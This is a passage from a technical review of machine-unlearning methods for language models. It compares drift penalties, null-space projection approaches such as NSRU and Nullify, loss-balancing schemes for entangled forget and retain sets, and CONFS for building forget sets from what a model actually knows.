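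The penalty keeps the weights close to their old values but doesn't give the model a new answer, so it doesn't rule out gibberish either, as Choi and colleagues concede.

*OPT-OUT* also compares the Wasserstein distance with others, and the Manhattan penalty almost prevented forgetting. Its size may be the whole explanation. Suppose training moves each of eight billion weights by 0.00001:

| Distance | Value | Penalty at a strength of 0.1 |
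|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Euclidean | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| First-order Wasserstein over all weights | at most 0.00001 | at most 0.000001 |

A typical training loss is around 1, so a Manhattan penalty of 8,000 would overwhelm it, while the Wasserstein penalty would have almost no effect. Because the same $\mu$ has such different effects, a fair comparison has to tune it for each distance. Choi and colleagues give one strength for SNAP, 0.1, and no separate values for the Euclidean and Fisher penalties. A weaker Manhattan penalty might have worked well.

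The last row casts doubt on the effect of the Wasserstein penalty too. If the penalty averaged over all the weights in this way, a strength of 0.1 would be far too weak to explain the gains. The calculation could come out differently if the code treats each matrix separately, takes further roots or rescales the result, so anyone reusing the penalty should check its size during training before attributing any gains to it.

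### Updates that leave retained questions alone

A drift regulariser penalises every change to the weights. Several methods from 2026 instead allow large changes, but only in certain directions. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the tool they share, *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which finds the main directions in a collection of activations. The methods apply SVD to activations from the forget set to find which directions to suppress, and to activations from the retain set to find which to protect.

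Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, take the second route. Their method, NSRU, works on the attention matrices in the last 16 layers:

1. Run the retain questions through the original model. For each matrix, record its input at the last token of the question.
2. Find the main directions of these inputs by SVD, up to a maximum of 128. Keep the fewest that account for 90% of the total squared length along those directions, and store them as the columns of a matrix $U$.
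3. Leave the original matrix $W$ as it is, and train an addition of the form

$$\Delta W = s\,B A\,(I - U U^\top)$$

$A$ and $B$ are the small matrices that LoRA trains, $s$ is a constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor in brackets removes the protected directions from every input, as in AlphaEdit and rank-one concept redirection. The added term therefore has no effect on an input that consists only of those directions, however large $A$ and $B$ become.

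Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional case, that the retain questions all produce inputs along the first axis and "Who is Peter Parker?" produces (0.8, 0.6). The projection leaves (0, 0.6), which is enough for training to change the answer. A question about Gamora that is missing from the retain set might produce (0.95, 0.31), of which (0, 0.31) remains. The update will then affect that answer about half as strongly as the answer about Peter Parker. The developer still has to find good neighbour questions, because they determine which directions the method protects.

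The projection does not determine what the model should reply, so Ju and colleagues also train the model to refuse. For each question in the forget set, another language model writes a target reply that explains that the question asks for personal information, then politely declines and offers to talk about something broader. The loss combines a term for learning this reply, a gradient ascent term on the old answer and an ordinary retain term.

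The table shows the results for ten TOFU authors. *Extraction strength* is the share of an old answer that the model completes word for word when given the beginning, so it should be low. The last column shows the word overlap with the planned refusal. TRU is an earlier method that also trains on structured refusals.

| Method | Extraction strength | Overlap on retained answers | Model utility | Overlap with planned refusal |
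|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| TRU | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| NSRU | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| NSRU without the projection | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| NSRU without the retain term | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| NSRU without the penalty on old answers | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The projection helps preserve utility, but the ordinary retain term contributes more. Removing the projection lowered utility from 0.69 to 0.61, while keeping it and removing the retain term lowered utility to zero. Ju and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers only the immediate effect of small updates, and only for inputs close to the protected directions. The method records one token per question, so the inputs at later tokens of the answer may not be close to those directions. The gradient ascent term also has no lower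 bound, so it can eventually turn a small unprotected component into a large change.

The last row shows that a model can refuse as trained and still keep the knowledge hidden. That version matched the planned refusals most closely, but when given the start of an old answer, it could still complete most of it word for word.

NSRU does badly on TOFU's forget quality, scoring $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ when forgetting ten authors and $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$ when forgetting twenty. NPO scored 0.088 on the ten-author task, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the model lost most of its other answers. Ju and colleagues reply that forget quality alone doesn't capture this trade-off. A low score is expected because a model trained to refuse is unlikely to resemble a retrained one, but a company that has promised to imitate retraining couldn't use NSRU.

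On hazardous biology, NSRU lowered the Zephyr model's accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3%. Its MMLU score fell by only about one point, to 56.5%, and its average on closely related subjects, such as college biology and genetics, also fell by about one point. The rival methods did much worse in Ju and colleagues' test, where RMU lowered MMLU to 23.0%, which is below chance. But when Ling and colleagues used RMU on the same model, it kept MMLU at 56.5% with about the same amount of forgetting, so Ju and colleagues' comparison probably overstates NSRU's advantage.

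Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts an adapter, a small extra matrix that starts as the identity and so changes nothing at first. Training penalises $\lVert \Delta U H_R \rVert^2$, where $\Delta U$ is here the change in the adapter and $H_R$ holds the activations for the retain set. The penalty therefore applies only to changes that would alter those activations.

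*Nullify* (2026) calculates one matrix per layer, without any training, to steer the activations for questions about the target away from the memorised answer. It restricts this correction to directions at right angles to the retained activations. On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, it had the best forget quality and the shortest running time of the methods compared.

*Nullify* also shows that the distance between weights can reveal little about how much a system's behaviour has changed. Every drift regulariser in this section would be zero for its frozen model, although the system now answers differently. If the developer releases the weights, a user can get the original model back by leaving out the steering step.

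### When forgetting and retaining conflict

Projection works well if the target and its neighbours use different directions. When the directions overlap, protecting the neighbours also protects the target. This overlap is called *retain-forget entanglement*, and *Machine Unlearning under Retain–Forget Entanglement* deals with it by controlling the losses instead of the weights. The paper divides the retain set into *adjacent* examples, which are close to the target, and *remote* ones.

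The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote examples at its original level. Write $d = L_{\text{remote}}(\theta) - L_{\text{remote}}(\theta_0)$ for the damage so far. Training minimises

$$-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda d + \frac{c}{2}d^2$$

and updates $\lambda$ to $\lambda + c\,d$ after each step, where $c$ is a positive constant. If the model starts to lose remote knowledge, $d$ is positive, $\lambda$ grows and the next step protects that knowledge more. The developer doesn't have to guess the right balance in advance. For Peter Parker, this phase would remove him while keeping the capital of France, and would probably damage Gamora and Nebula along the way.

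The second phase repairs the adjacent examples. It computes the gradient that would improve them, and removes any part that would change the forget loss or the remote loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(g_{\text{adjacent}} - \text{Proj}_V\, g_{\text{adjacent}}\big)$$

$V$ is the space spanned by the gradients of the other two losses, and $\text{Proj}_V$ projects a gradient onto $V$. For small steps, the adjacent loss falls in proportion to the step size $\eta$, while the other two change only in proportion to $\eta^2$.

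Holding the average forget loss constant doesn't keep every fact forgotten. Suppose the forget set has two facts, each with a loss of 4, so the model gives each correct answer a probability of about 2%. Repairing the neighbours could lower one loss to 0.1 and raise the other to 7.9. The average is still 4, but the model now gives the first answer a probability of 90%. In the paper's experiments, accuracy on the forget set climbed while the average loss stayed steady.

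The remedy is a Wasserstein penalty on these losses. The forget term becomes $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha W_2^2$, where $W_2$ compares the sorted losses before and after the repair. In the example, $W_2$ is 3.9, so the penalty would detect the problem. Because the losses are sorted, $W_2$ doesn't depend on which forgotten fact has which loss. This is harmless here, since it only matters that none of the losses gets low.

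In the main test, an image classifier had to forget aquarium fish and still recognise other fish. Test accuracy fell from 90% to 2% on aquarium fish and from 80% to 78% on the other fish. With DELETE, a rival method, the classifier forgot aquarium fish just as well, but its accuracy on the other fish was only 3%. Without the Wasserstein term, accuracy was higher on the other fish, at 87%, but also on aquarium fish, at 14%.

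The one language test used a classifier that sorts sentences into toxic and normal. The researchers first trained it on data that labelled every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal, then made it unlearn the wrong labels on the toxic ones. The share of toxic sentences about LGBTQ people that it misclassified as normal fell from 78% to 14%, while its accuracy on harmless sentences about them fell from 95% to 86%.

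Both tests used classifiers, so they don't show what a chat model would write. After the first phase, a chat model might produce gibberish, as it can after other forms of suppression. One could use a refusal loss in that phase instead and keep the rest of the scheme, with neighbour questions as the adjacent set.

Jin and Bu (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, use a simpler method to control how the two losses compete. They rescale the forget and retain gradients so that neither dominates, and adapt the learning rate during training.

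### Forgetting what the model never knew

Some drift serves no purpose, because the forget set includes facts the model never learned. A person who asks a company to forget them can list their details but can't see which ones the model learned. *Confess What You Know* calls this mismatch between the forget set and the model's knowledge *forget-set misalignment* and measures its effects with TOFU.

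The researchers chose 20 fictional authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model had learned the first two groups but not the third. They ran gradient ascent for 60 steps, once on the first group alone and once on the first and third together. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers.

| Questions | Before | Forget set of known facts | Forget set of known and unknown facts |
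|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Known facts about the same authors, left out of the forget set | 0.996 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Other fictitious authors | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

Adding unknown facts hardly improved forgetting, but it did much more damage to answers about other authors. The damage was smaller in the replies themselves than in the probabilities. Word overlap fell from 0.64 with known facts only to 0.61 with both kinds on the other fictitious authors, and from 0.78 to 0.75 on real authors.

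A simple approximation explains where the damage comes from. If $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_R$ the gradient on the retain set, one step of gradient ascent of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\, \langle g_F, g_R \rangle$$

The inner product is large when the two gradients point the same way. It stayed small for facts the model knew, which suggests that the update acted mainly on knowledge about those authors. It was much larger for facts the model had never learned. When there is no stored fact to remove, the update changes whatever the model uses to answer such questions in general.

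Gradient ascent pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, which often include the words of an answer the model never learned. NPO weakens the push only as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model, so it wouldn't prevent the first pushes. Every answer gets the full push at the start, whether or not the model had learned the fact.

If a forget set covers too few facts about a person, the forgetting doesn't spread to the rest. When researchers trained a model to forget five facts about an author, the other five facts it knew lost about as much probability as facts about different authors, which reflects the general damage from training. A developer therefore can't make up for a short forget set by training harder on it.

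The paper's remedy, CONFS, builds the list from the model's own answers:

1. Ask the model what it knows about the target.
2. Break its replies into triples of subject, relation and object, such as Peter Parker, aunt, May.
3. Use each triple to ask for further details, and repeat.
4. Drop claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently when asked again, since it probably made them up.
5. Turn the remaining triples into questions for the forget set.

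The fourth step checks only the model's answers, so a false claim that appears every time stays on the list. That is reasonable for someone who wants a chatbot to stop spreading a false story about them. But CONFS can find only what the model outputs when asked, and a model that has already had refusal training may refuse to answer at all.

Unknown facts may matter less for refusal training than for gradient ascent, the only method tested in the experiment with unknown facts. If the model never knew an answer, "I don't know" is true, and without refusal training the model may well have invented something. GPT-4 wrote SNAP's questions and probably knows more about Spider-Man than a small Llama model does, so the Llama model probably never knew some of the answers it refused to give.
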